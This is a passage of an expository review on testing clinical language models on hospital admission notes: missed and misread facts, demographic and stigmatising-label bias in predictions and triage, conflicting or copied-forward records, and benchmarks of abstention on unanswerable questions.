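The splenectomy adds one percentage point to the predicted risk without a fever and three with a fever. A model can produce this pattern without combining the two facts, because a logistic layer multiplies the odds (the risk divided by one minus the risk) by a fixed factor for each fact. Here the splenectomy multiplies the odds by about 1.3 in both rows. A model that had learned that fever is especially dangerous without a spleen would use a clearly larger factor in the second row.

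### Facts the model does not find

The best evidence from real admission notes concerns a single risk factor, residence in a nursing home or other long-term care facility during the past year. This matters because up to half of the residents carry bacteria that resist several antibiotics. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* (Goodman, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to search 2,087 notes from 13 hospitals in Maryland for this risk factor.

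At the 12 hospitals of one health system, the model identified 74 of the 76 patients whom human reviewers had identified (97%) and correctly ruled out 98% of the others. The coded field for where a patient came from would have identified only 25 of the 76. Among intensive care patients at Johns Hopkins, the corresponding figures for the model were 96% and 93%.

Both misses in the first group involved abbreviations, one of them an informal short name for a local facility. The 21 false alarms had more varied causes. Six patients lived in independent housing for older people, and three notes only recommended a facility for the future. The model's safety filter also blocked three notes because they mentioned violence or self-harm. Blocked notes get no prediction, so a hospital would have to notice when this happens.

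The researchers then clarified the prompt and ran it on the Johns Hopkins notes, where the model disagreed with the reviewers 44 times. A second review found that the model was right in 37 of these cases. According to the corrected labels, 81 patients had lived in a facility, and the model had identified 80 of them while the reviewers had identified only 46. This comparison favors the model because nobody rechecked the notes on which the two agreed, but it shows that human labels can be a poor standard for facts that are easy to overlook.

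The prompt in this study named the risk factor, whereas a model predicting death must pick out the relevant facts without such a hint.

Some risk factors never reach the admission note because nobody finds them in the old chart. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could find them. The benchmark, BRIE, has 508 questions about 68 Stanford patients with a median of 400 notes each. A language model wrote the questions about what a doctor would want to know when admitting the patient, and the answers had to come from earlier notes. Physicians checked the questions and answers.

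The main score, fact recall, is the share of facts in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. Across nine models and five ways of supplying the record, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.78. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest when given as many recent notes as it could take, but it still missed more than a fifth of the facts. In a sample of 50 questions, 99.2% of the facts in the models' answers were faithful to the record.

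Recall was 0.10 to 0.20 lower when the answer required facts from several encounters. One question was about the pancreatitis history of a patient with upper abdominal pain. Gemini 2.5 Pro found two episodes linked to alcohol, in December 2020 and May 2022, but left out admissions in June and August 2022 when the patient's lipase, an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis, was normal. Everything in the answer was true, but a doctor relying on it might have been too quick to diagnose pancreatitis again.

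The age of a note also mattered. GPT-5.4 could not find the treatment plan for a patient's first episode of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, because the note was too far back in the record to fit in the model's input. Searching the record first and giving the model only the most relevant passages avoided this problem and used 69% less text on average. This approach did not help with scattered facts, for which recall still fell by 0.13.

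BRIE probably overstates how much medically important information the models left out, because it counts every fact equally and doctors can disagree about what belongs in an answer. The researchers prepared other valid answers for 87 questions, and scoring each response against the valid answer it matched best raised recall by 0.12. The patients also had unusually long records, with at least 100 earlier notes each.

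An older study, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025), examined GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Of these summaries, 47% omitted clinically relevant information, 42% contained invented information and 10% contained an inaccuracy. The omissions were mostly in the physical examination and the history of the complaint, which are also central to an admission note. Most errors were minor, with an average potential for harm of 0.57 on a scale up to 7.

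The 42% rate of invention can't be compared directly with the later 0.8% rate, because the first is a percentage of summaries and the second is a percentage of facts. If each fact has a 99.2% chance of being faithful, a summary with 50 facts has about a one in three chance of containing at least one unfaithful fact (1 − 0.992^50 = 0.33).

### Checking for omissions

An evaluator can check an invented fact against the record, but finding an omission requires knowing what should have been there. Asking a second language model whether anything is missing works badly.

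*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models used as judges notice errors and omissions in notes of medical consultations, not admissions. The researchers took notes that matched the conversation and removed, added or altered one fact in each. A good judge should score the changed note lower than the original, which guessing would achieve half the time. Eight versions of the judge did this in 79 to 94% of pairs when a fact was added or altered, but in only 50 to 63% when a fact was removed. Rewording the question did not make the judges usable.

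Having a model list the facts in the conversation first, then check each one against the note, helped find omissions. One system built this way flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A single long prompt with the same steps flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes. Both therefore missed most omissions, especially when the missing fact still appeared under another heading in the note.

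This casts doubt on low omission rates that come from a model judge. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) reports omissions in only 1.7% of GPT-4o's written reasoning and unsupported claims in 7.7%. A language model made these judgments, though a clinical expert reviewed 200 of them. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in 147 AI-written chart summaries, where clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 inventions.

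Listing every fact in a long record produces too many possible omissions, so an evaluator also needs to know which facts matter. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 admissions to predict which sentences from a patient's notes doctors would include in their summary of the hospital stay. For a new patient, their system checks whether an AI-written summary includes the content of the 100 highest-ranked sentences. Two clinicians reviewed the ten strongest possible omissions for each of 25 admissions. The system found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one clinician confirmed, compared with 3.3 for a system that asked a language model to judge importance.

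The same method could rank the facts in an admission note, though nobody has tested it on these notes. It learns from what doctors usually write, so it may also miss a risk factor that doctors often leave out.

### Facts the model misreads

Admission notes mention many conditions that the patient doesn't currently have. In the MIMIC-IV records of 43 patients, *ClinicalBench* (2026) counted 3,943 links to clinical facts, of which 442 were absent, 94 only possible and 71 in the past. With a few conditional and hypothetical ones, these made up 15.7% of the total, all of which a model would get wrong if it treated every mentioned condition as present. Recording the status of each fact raised scores by an average of 16 points on questions that depended on that status.

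Van Aken and colleagues found that negation did not generally mislead CORe. The errors occurred in single notes, especially with medical phrases such as "abstinent from alcohol", which the model turned into alcohol dependence syndrome. Since that phrase is ambiguous, the evaluator should compare several wordings:

- "has never drunk alcohol"
- "abstinent from alcohol"
- "abstinent from alcohol since treatment for dependence in 2010"

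The predicted probability of alcohol dependence should be lowest for the first and highest for the last. If a note that says "has never drunk alcohol" gets a higher prediction than one that doesn't mention alcohol, the model is responding to the word "alcohol" rather than to what the note says about it.

Generative models can make the same kind of error. *NSIDDx* (2026) describes a system for suggesting diagnoses where medical resources are scarce. The system sometimes recorded denied symptoms as present, listing coughing up blood for a patient who had denied it. It also changed "no remarkable family history" to hereditary fructose intolerance, a rare inherited disorder.

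The system also treated unmentioned symptoms as absent. In a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, it listed seven symptoms as absent, but the patient had denied only one and the model had inferred the rest. These supposed absences lowered the score of the correct diagnosis. Evaluators should therefore ask about facts that the note doesn't mention and accept only "not recorded" as the right answer.

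Models also sometimes treat a patient's past conditions as current, as an expert found in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*. A stroke ten years ago is still a risk factor, but it should not be listed as a new diagnosis for this admission.

NSIDDx failed to extract the facts in about 2% of cases, but its suggestions left out the correct diagnosis in about 25%. This gap suggests that the model missed most of these diagnoses even though it had the facts. However, a case can count as successfully extracted even if one symptom is wrong, and these cases were not admission notes.

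### Age, gender and ethnicity in 2021

Evaluators can easily test how much weight a model gives to age, because nearly every note includes it and they can change it without changing anything else. In their original study, van Aken and colleagues took 20 notes and varied the patient's age in each from 18 up to the label for patients over 90. CORe's predicted risk of death generally rose with age, as it should, but it also peaked at certain ages for no medical reason. At those ages, an unusually large share of patients in the data had died.

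Chance alone can produce such peaks in the data. About 33,000 training notes spread over some 70 ages average fewer than 500 notes per age. At a true death rate of 10%, the observed rates for two neighbouring ages could easily differ by two percentage points. A doctor would ignore this difference, but an encoder model that treats 73 and 74 as separate words may learn it.

A follow-up extended the test to all 9,829 notes in the test set and to three encoder models. van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, also varied gender and ethnicity. The models had similar AUROC scores for predicting death but used age very differently:

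| Model | AUROC for death | Average predicted risk, no ethnicity mentioned | Effect of age on predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | 84.28% | 33.3% | Small rise after 60, steeper after 90 |
| CORe | 84.04% | 24.3% | Strong, with peaks and dips from the training data |
| BioBERT | 82.55% | 12.0% | Almost none before 90 |

BioBERT lost less than two points of AUROC while practically ignoring age, one of the most important risk factors for death. Other facts in the note, such as chronic illnesses and medications, probably carried much of the same information. A healthy 85-year-old's note would lack those facts, so the predicted risk of death could be much too low. The table also shows a calibration problem, since only about 10% of the patients died.

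All three models predicted a higher risk of cardiac dysrhythmia (an abnormal heart rhythm) for patients aged 73 than for the same patients aged 74. An evaluator can check for this by changing the age one year at a time. The predicted risk should change fairly smoothly with age, so a sudden jump between neighbouring ages is a warning sign.

Gender had a small effect on the predicted risk of death. In the 20 notes, CORe's predictions were 5% higher for men on average, which the researchers considered medically reasonable. In the larger test, they were 24.5% for men and 23.9% for women, while PubMedBERT's were slightly higher for women. All three models gave their lowest predictions when the note described the patient as transgender. The models learned this pattern from only seven transgender patients in the training data, most of them probably young, and it could harm an older transgender patient.

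Mentioning any ethnicity lowered the predicted risk of death by no more than one percentage point on average. More worryingly, CORe and BioBERT gave lower probabilities for many diagnoses when the note described the patient as African American. PubMedBERT, which had the best AUROC, was the most sensitive to both gender and ethnicity.

These models are now outdated, but the method still works, and Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues used a version of it for vital signs. An evaluator has to decide beforehand which changes in the prediction are medically justified. Age should usually affect the predicted risk of death, but the word "White" in an otherwise identical note should hardly affect it.

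### Labels that lower a patient's priority

In October 2026, Jarrett and colleagues published a study in *npj Digital Medicine* that measured such effects against real patients' outcomes, though it concerned emergency triage rather than admission notes. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the researchers used emergency records from Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess to pair patients who seemed equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. Three open-source language models had to choose which patient in each pair should have priority. Given neutral clinical information, they chose correctly much more often than chance.

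The researchers then added one detail to the summary of the patient who would deteriorate and checked whether the model switched priority to the other patient. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 of these comparisons, covering 18 kinds of detail. Depending on the model and hospital, describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused a switch in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. The frequent-visitor label did some harm in every combination of model and hospital. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

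Patients who visit often may still be at high risk. Someone who came to the department 17 times in a year may have a serious chronic illness, and staff who have seen the patient so often may be less alert to a new illness. The models may have learned the same bias from text that people wrote.

Stigmatising wording did more harm than neutral wording in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But the two wordings don't always describe the same facts. One pair contrasts "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" with "17 visits in the past 12 months". Chronic conditions are themselves a risk factor, so part of the difference may be medical. Another pair contrasts treated opioid use disorder with heroin injected the same day. The second patient is in more danger, for example from a heart valve infection, so lowering that patient's priority is medically wrong as well as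 prejudiced.

Other studies found that the description of a patient can change a model's decisions. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, reported that stigmatising language in clinical notes skews these decisions. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested positive and negative versions of 32 characteristics that can stand in for social or economic background, and found discriminatory behaviour in triage.

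The evidence on race seems to conflict at first. *Disparity Laundering*, a preprint that appeared eight days after UT Southwestern's announcement, tested teams of language models on 120 emergency cases from MIMIC. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) reports that adding the word "Black" made the teams' decisions more urgent in 57 of 60 runs and less urgent in none.

Both results can be right. Jarrett and colleagues looked for changes that harmed a patient who was about to deteriorate. A shift towards greater urgency would not count as such a harm, but it could be unfair to patients who then have to wait longer. An evaluator should report all changes in priority, not only the harmful ones. The evaluator should also test the system as the hospital will use it, since a team of models may behave differently from a single one.

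### Similar patients with different diagnoses

Changing one fact at a time can't show whether a model combines many facts correctly. *SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared real patients instead. The "contradictory evidence" in its title refers to contrasts between patients, not contradictions within one record. The input was structured data from the first 24 hours in intensive care, with 448 items per patient and no notes. The labels were billing codes, which leave some conditions unrecorded.

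The researchers chose 200 diseases and built the pairs for each one as follows:

1. Train a conventional model to recognise the disease, and keep the 20 items that help it most.
2. Measure the distance between two patients as the average difference in these items. Numerical items run from 0 to 1, and a yes-or-no item adds 1 if the patients differ.
3. Calculate the distances between patients who all have the disease. Call a pair similar if its distance is in the lowest quarter of this range, and dissimilar if it is in the highest quarter.
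4. Form similar pairs in which only one patient has the disease, and dissimilar pairs in which both do.

The language model sees one patient at a time, with all 448 items, and says whether the patient has the disease. It gets credit for a pair only if it is right about both patients. These are the results for some of the 13 models, with two simple strategies for comparison:

| Model or strategy | Similar pairs, single patients correct | Similar pairs, both correct | Dissimilar pairs, both correct |
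|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (medical) | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Tossing a coin | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always "no disease" | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Most of GPT-4o's fall from 0.68 to 0.37 comes from requiring it to get both patients in a pair right. Overall, the model recognised 50% of patients with a disease and correctly ruled it out in 85% of those without it. If its errors within a pair were unrelated, it would get both patients right about 43% of the time (0.50 × 0.85). The remaining drop to 37% suggests that it tends to give similar patients the same answer even when their diagnoses differ. Llama did worse on pairs than random guessing would.

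The two percentages for GPT-4o also show a bias towards "no disease", which Yu and colleagues found in every model. In a hospital, this bias means missed diagnoses. It comes partly from the cut-off, which was a confidence of 50%. Lowering the cut-off to between 43% and 48% let the models recognise 10 to 15 percentage points more of the sick patients, with GPT-4o rising from 52% to 65%, but it also caused more false alarms. GPT-4o's AUROC was about 0.83, so its confidence contained useful information that its yes-or-no answers left out.

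Yu and colleagues sorted all 128,904 wrong answers into four types, using the explanations that the models had written:

| Error type | Share | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial neglect | 34.0% | Considered separate clues but did not combine them |
| Feature misweighting | 23.1% | Gave a clue too much or too little importance |
| Comorbidity conflation | 22.7% | Confused the diagnosis with another illness the patient had |
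| Biomarker omission | 20.3% | Mentioned a key test result but disregarded it in the answer |

Biomarker omission is a weighting error despite its name, because the model had found the result. Weighting errors therefore made up about 43% of all errors. None of the error types covers a fact that the model failed to find, as expected when every fact has its own labelled field. The shares would be different with admission notes. Among stronger models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, nearly half the errors were failures to combine clues.

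These shares are only a rough guide, because a written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer and some of the paper's examples are puzzling. In two of them, the model concludes that a patient has the disease in a task where every patient has it, which should count as correct. In another, GPT-4o bases its answer partly on a numbered diagnosis field in the input, so some of the billing information may have leaked into the data, which would inflate the models' scores.

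A hospital can apply the same idea to its own admission notes. Clinicians could pick pairs of patients who looked alike on arrival but turned out to have different illnesses, such as pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung, and confirm each diagnosis from the full chart instead of the codes. The admission notes must contain some finding that distinguishes the two illnesses, or even a perfect model could only guess. If the model gets a pair wrong, the evaluator can check whether it identified that finding, then delete the finding from the note to see whether the prediction changes.

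## Testing the model on contradictory and noisy records

The tests so far change or remove a fact in the note and treat the rest of the record as true, but hospital records often contain errors. In the invented patient's note, for example, the history and the medication list give conflicting information about warfarin.

### Kinds of defect

An evaluator should test each kind of defect separately, because the right response differs.

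| Defect | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict within the note | "Not on anticoagulants" in the history, warfarin in the medication list | Report both entries and the predictions that depend on them |
| Conflict between note and table | Heart rate of 124 in the note, 84 in the vital-signs table for the same time | Report both values |
| Outdated text | "Lives at home", pasted from a note written before the patient moved to a nursing home | Treat it as old information |
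| Missing value | No temperature | Report that it is missing, and don't assume it is normal |
| Typing error | "Warfrin", or a temperature of 150.1°F | Read "warfrin" as warfarin, but flag the impossible temperature |
| Unsupported question | "What was the heart rate after the second antibiotic dose?" when staff gave only one | Decline to answer and explain why |

Outdated text often comes from copy-forward, the practice of pasting text from an earlier note into a new one. A model abstains when it declines to answer because the record does not support an answer. Abstention is right in that case, but a model that abstained because a drug name was misspelt would be of little use.

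### How common the defects are

Notes and tables from the same hospital often disagree. For Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *EHRCon*, annotators compared 105 MIMIC-III notes with 13 tables from the same database. They checked 4,101 items, such as a laboratory value or a drug that staff had given, and 1,168 (28%) did not match. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Error-Free EHRs*, added statements that need interpretation, such as a description of a trend. Their dataset, EHR-ReasonCon, apparently uses the same 105 notes. These are the shares of items that did not match:

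| Type of note | EHRCon | EHR-ReasonCon |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 727 of 1,908 (38%) | 1,456 of 3,497 (42%) |
| Doctors' notes | 300 of 1,530 (20%) | 453 of 2,841 (16%) |
| Nursing notes | 141 of 663 (21%) | 286 of 1,704 (17%) |

Many of these conflicts are harmless. EHRCon counted a mismatch if even one detail differed, and 56% of the discrepancies were about time. In 58% of those, the note and the table were an hour apart, possibly because of a software fault, so one-hour differences account for about a third of all the discrepancies. Other conflicts are due to under-coding, such as a missing code for high blood pressure. But 18% of the inconsistencies were in the medication tables, where a mismatch can be dangerous.

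Discharge summaries had the highest rates of conflict. Both van Aken's and Zurdo Tagliabue's teams made their admission notes from discharge summaries, but they left out the account of the hospital stay, so the sections they kept may contain fewer conflicts.

Copying text forward from earlier notes is even more common. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analysed 104 million clinical notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier documentation. About half of the duplicated text came from a different author.

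In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) studied progress notes that junior doctors wrote in an American intensive care unit. Copied text is often still true, but a reviewer who compared the copied text in 173 notes with medication records, orders and reports found 521 errors in 149 of the notes (86%). Most of the errors (61%) were omissions, such as an antibiotic missing from the plan. Another 28% were statements that conflicted with what staff had done, and 11% were statements that had been true when first written but no longer were. One note included "holding quetiapine" although the patient was still receiving the drug.

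Copying may not have caused all the omissions, since a doctor can also forget an antibiotic when typing a plan from scratch. Excluding the omissions leaves 201 errors, still more than one false or outdated statement per note. Only one person reviewed the notes, and error rates differ between hospitals. *From Sentiment to Signal* cites an audit in which 58% of the notes with copied text contained errors.

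All of these were progress notes. An admission note is usually the first note of the stay, so any text copied into it probably comes from an earlier visit. That text may be months or years old, and a medication list can change a good deal in that time.

A note can also differ from what the patient said. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Some of these are reasonable omissions, because a short note can't include everything.

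### The warfarin conflict

Suppose that the invented patient has an 8% risk of serious bleeding during the stay if they take warfarin and a 2% risk if they don't. A model can respond to the conflict in three ways:

| Response | If the patient takes warfarin | If the patient has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the history | Predicts 2%, and staff may add a second anticoagulant | Predicts 2%, which is right by luck |
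| Follow the medication list | Predicts 8%, which is right by luck | Predicts 8%, and staff may withhold protection against clots |
| Report the conflict | Gives both figures, and staff find out that 8% applies | Gives both figures, and staff find out that 2% applies |

Only the last response is safe without further checking, because the others depend on a guess. A model could also predict a risk between those for patients who take warfarin and those who don't. If half the patients with this conflict take warfarin, a prediction of 5% for the whole group would be perfectly calibrated but wrong for every patient.

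A fixed rule such as "always follow the medication list" doesn't reliably resolve contradictions, because the list in an admission note shows what the patient is supposed to take at home, which may differ from what they take. Grattan and colleagues could use the hospital's medication record as their standard because nurses record each dose they give, but no nurse records the doses taken at home. EHRCon treats neither the notes nor the tables as the truth, since both can contain errors.

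Some conflicts can be settled with more information. The quickest check is to ask the patient. The medication entry may also have a date, or a pharmacy may know when the patient last collected the drug. Doctors can also order an INR, a blood test that measures how slowly blood clots. Warfarin raises the INR, but so can a severe infection, which this patient may have.

The model should still estimate the risk of death as usual when the record conflicts on whether the patient takes warfarin, and it should report the conflict alongside the risk of bleeding. The patient's NEWS2 score of 13 calls for an emergency response whether or not they take warfarin, so omitting the estimate of the risk of death would remove a useful warning. An encoder model outputs only probabilities, so a hospital that uses one needs a separate check for conflicts.

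### Whether models detect conflicts

Language models can find many conflicts when asked to look for them. EHR-ReasonCon (2026) introduced a system that splits a note into sections, extracts the facts and searches the tables for each one. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system correctly classified 77% of the facts in discharge summaries, 80% in doctors' notes and 73% in nursing notes. With MedGemma, it classified only 29 to 50% correctly. The most common error with every model was to stop searching the tables too early.

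These scores count correct classifications of all facts, including those that match the tables. In the doctors' notes, 84% of the facts were consistent with the tables, so a system that extracted every fact and always answered "consistent" would score about 84% without finding any conflicts. That is more than the 80% the tested system scored with Gemini. The scores don't show what share of the real conflicts the tested system found.

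Planted contradictions make a model's errors easier to measure because the evaluator knows where they are. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested models on general documents, some of which contained one sentence that contradicted the rest. In one setting, GPT-4o missed 21% of the contradictory documents and wrongly flagged 30% of the consistent ones. Newer models probably do better, but false alarms at that rate would be a serious problem in a hospital. If 5% of admission notes contained a contradiction, only about one in eight flagged notes would actually have one.

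Outcome prediction is harder in one respect, because nobody tells the model to look for a conflict. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models would question implausible evidence without a specific warning. They replaced the treatment in reports of real clinical trials with an invented word, an unrelated drug, an object such as a SIM card, or a poison. The models then had to compare the treatment with an alternative and could answer "uncertain".

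The models mostly answered as if the evidence were sound. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, no model's share of "uncertain" answers rose by as much as 13 percentage points on average. One model explained the SIM card as a flat and possibly absorbable material. The questions asked what the studies showed, so the models were partly right to follow the evidence. But a model that rationalises implausible evidence in this way may also rationalise an impossible temperature in a patient's record.

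### EHR-RobustGym

*EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, September 2026) is the largest recent test that uses questions the data cannot answer. It draws on the structured data of 365,000 patients in MIMIC-IV and contains 5,486 pairs of questions, 1,008 for testing and the rest for training. The two questions in each pair differ in a single condition, and the data support an answer to only one of them.

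The model sees one question at a time and searches the database by writing code. For a supported question, it has to give the right answer. For an unsupported one, it has to answer "NULL", and its searches must have turned up evidence that the question can't be answered. A refusal without that evidence counts as a failure. The unsupported questions fail for one of three reasons:

| What is missing | Example | GPT-5.4 correct |
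|---|---|---|
| A record | The date of a patient's second heart-rhythm test, when there was only one | 58.3% |
| A value | The dose for an insulin entry that staff marked as not given | 65.8% |
| A combination of records | The first insulin dose after potassium rose above 6.0, when no dose followed | 43.2% |

These are the success rates of the seven models that Qiao and colleagues tested without extra training, in percent:

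| Model | All, supported | All, unsupported | Vital signs, supported | Vital signs, unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3 | 55.8 | 63.6 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4 | 58.4 | 72.7 | 30.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5 | 26.3 | 60.6 | 24.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82.4 | 37.1 | 81.8 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.6 | 53.5 | 72.7 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7 | 28.5 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.7 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
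| Average | 62.2 | 37.9 | 53.2 | 26.8 |

The test set has only 33 vital-sign pairs, so the results for them are imprecise. GPT-5.4's drop from 63.6% to 48.5% is a difference of five questions, which could easily be due to chance. Gemini got 14 fewer questions right and Claude 12 fewer, so their drops are probably real.

The overall fall from 62.2% to 37.9% is also an imperfect measure of how models handle defective records. Half the questions are about groups of patients, and models had to withhold any result that covered fewer than five people. About a quarter of all the unsupported questions test this rule, which has little to do with defects in the record. GPT-5.4 got only 21.5% of them right. On questions about a single patient, the seven models averaged 76.8% when the question was supported and 49.5% when it wasn't. Both scores are higher than the overall ones, but the fall is slightly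 larger.

GPT-4.1 and Claude failed in opposite ways. GPT-4.1 abstained, by answering "NULL", on 81% of the unsupported questions, but it had found adequate evidence for only about a third of those answers. Claude abstained on 29% and was usually justified when it did. A hospital that compared only abstention rates would prefer GPT-4.1, although the two models succeeded about equally often (28.5% for GPT-4.1 and 26.3% for Claude).

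In one case, GPT-5.4 was asked for the earliest potassium result from a patient's first hospital stay, on the assumption that the patient had atrial fibrillation during that stay. The model found the diagnosis in the second stay, more than six years later, and gave a real potassium result from that stay instead of the one requested. Its explanation mentioned the mismatch, so a careful reader could have caught it, but software that used only the answer would have missed it.

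The models were also inconsistent across runs, so a single run can make a model look more reliable than it is. Qiao and colleagues ran the test four times and combined the supported and unsupported questions. GPT-5.4 answered 82.4% of them correctly at least once but only 44.5% correctly every time. For Gemini, the figures were 83.9% and 58.3%.

### Prompting and training

Telling the models to check whether the record supported the requested information made little difference. When Qiao and colleagues added a sentence with this instruction to the prompt, success on unsupported questions rose by 6.1 points for Claude and 3.2 for Gemini, but fell by half a point for GPT-5.4.

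Training had a much larger effect. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, started at 12.1% on supported questions and 5.9% on unsupported ones. The researchers first trained it on 1,000 successful examples from stronger models, which raised the scores to 42.4% and 34.7%. They then used reinforcement learning on another 1,000 questions, rewarding correct answers and justified abstentions. This raised the scores to 70.4% on supported questions and 62.6% on unsupported ones, the latter higher than any untrained model's score in the table.

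The trained model did equally well on types of question left out of its training. The researchers also trained a second version with the same rewards but a different algorithm, and it scored 67.9% and 54.8%. This version beat the untrained model on five other tests of questions about medical databases, so it had not simply memorised the format.

The mix of training questions affected how well the smaller Qwen3-8B performed. After training on 1,000 unsupported questions alone, it succeeded on 51.8% of the unsupported test questions and none of the supported ones. After training on 1,000 supported questions alone, it succeeded on 35.4% of the supported questions and 1.1% of the unsupported ones. An equal mix gave about 30% on both. A hospital that trained a model only on unsupported questions could end up with one that never answers.

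An important limit of EHR-RobustGym is that it alters the question, not the record. The researchers added no contradictions between entries, so the test can't show how a model would respond to the warfarin conflict. It also uses tables instead of notes and asks about past events instead of future outcomes. The models it tested are no longer the leading ones. Still, a model that misses that a patient had only one heart-rhythm test, even when given the full list, can't be relied on to detect a conflict in a long note.

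### The case that models tolerate noise

Other studies suggest that models cope well with imperfect text. In *Assessing the Impact of the Quality of Textual Data on Feature Representation* (2025), Sarwar and two co-authors added errors to MIMIC-III notes and measured how well models still predicted death. The notes came from the first 24 hours of intensive care for 35,774 patients, of whom 11.8% died. The researchers misspelt words and removed spaces until 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the words contained an error.

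AUROC changed little when fewer than 10% of the words were wrong and dropped more at higher error rates. The researchers call this larger drop significant in one place and not substantial in another, so it was probably modest. They also studied notes from Australian aged care homes, in which about 7.5% of the words contained errors. Correcting those notes with a language model changed the AUROC for predicting falls and depression by just 0.002 to 0.004, although the correction removed only about half the errors.

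This is good evidence that ordinary misspellings don't ruin an average score. It doesn't apply directly to generative models, because Sarwar's team used conventional classifiers on word counts or numerical summaries of the text. Most of these methods also kept only letters, which removed a temperature of 105.1 even from the undamaged notes, so typing errors in vital signs couldn't make their predictions any worse.

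In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested generative models (a GPT model and Llama) and the encoder model BlueBERT. To vary the input, they added typing errors, replaced words with similar-sounding ones, or removed words. The tasks were to identify the emotion in tweets, classify medical abstracts and answer questions about medical notes, so none involved predicting outcomes at admission.

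In 151 of 270 comparisons (56%), performance improved or fell by less than 5%. It fell by more than half in 15 comparisons, 12 of which involved the GPT model. Removing words hurt performance the most. This is a concern for admission notes, where losing the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

Some of the improvements are misleading. One abstract about gallbladder cancer was labelled "digestive system disease". The model classified the original as describing a tumour, which is also medically correct but counted as wrong. When the researchers damaged the words "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model's score improved because it gave the expected answer only after losing the most important fact in the text.

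The scoring could also hide errors. For the questions about notes, Joshi and colleagues measured how many words the model's answer shared with the reference answer. An answer with the wrong drug or dose can still match the reference in nearly every word.

The models in both studies probably tolerate noise because notes repeat information. Suppose that 5% of words are unreadable and three words in a note each show that the patient is in shock. If the errors are independent, all three will be unreadable in about one note in 8,000 (0.05³). A fact that depends on a single word, such as warfarin in a medication list, will be lost in one note in 20. A model can therefore keep a good AUROC and still miss warfarin in hundreds of patients.

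The argument for tolerance holds when errors are random, fairly rare and spread over a text that repeats its main points, but it doesn't hold for a fact that appears only once or an error that produces a believable value. Most readers would recognise "warfrin" as a mistake, but 101.5 typed instead of 105.1 doesn't look wrong. The argument also doesn't cover contradictions, which neither study tested and in which every word may be spelt correctly.

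### Building the test

A hospital can test how its model handles these defects in its own admission notes.

1. Choose the defects. The clinician reads about 100 recent admission notes alongside the medication and vital-signs tables and counts each kind of defect. The test should include the common ones and any rare ones that could seriously harm a patient.
2. Make matched notes. Start with notes that the clinician has confirmed are consistent, then add one defect to a copy of each. For outdated text, paste in a paragraph from an earlier admission. For a missing value, delete the temperature.
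3. Define the right response before running the model. The clinician writes down what the model should report and which predictions the defect affects.
4. Run the model several times per note and record how often the response changes.
5. Count the missed conflicts and the needless abstentions separately.

Conflicts work best in sets of four notes:

| | Warfarin on the list | No warfarin on the list |
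|---|---|---|
| History: "takes warfarin" | Consistent | Conflict |
| History: "not on anticoagulants" | Conflict | Consistent |

Each version of the history appears in one consistent note and one contradictory note, and so does each version of the list. A model that uses only the history or only the list therefore can't do better than chance. A model also can't pass by flagging every note that mentions warfarin.

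*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes a test in which models had to detect conflicts between a report and evidence from the image, with items grouped in sets of four. Systems that received only one kind of input got exactly half the items right and never got a whole set right. A model trained for the task flagged 97.7% of the inconsistent items and 0.6% of the consistent ones, and got all four items right in 94.4% of the sets. Reliable detection is therefore possible, at least for a narrow task with training, but admission notes are longer and can contain many more kinds of conflict.

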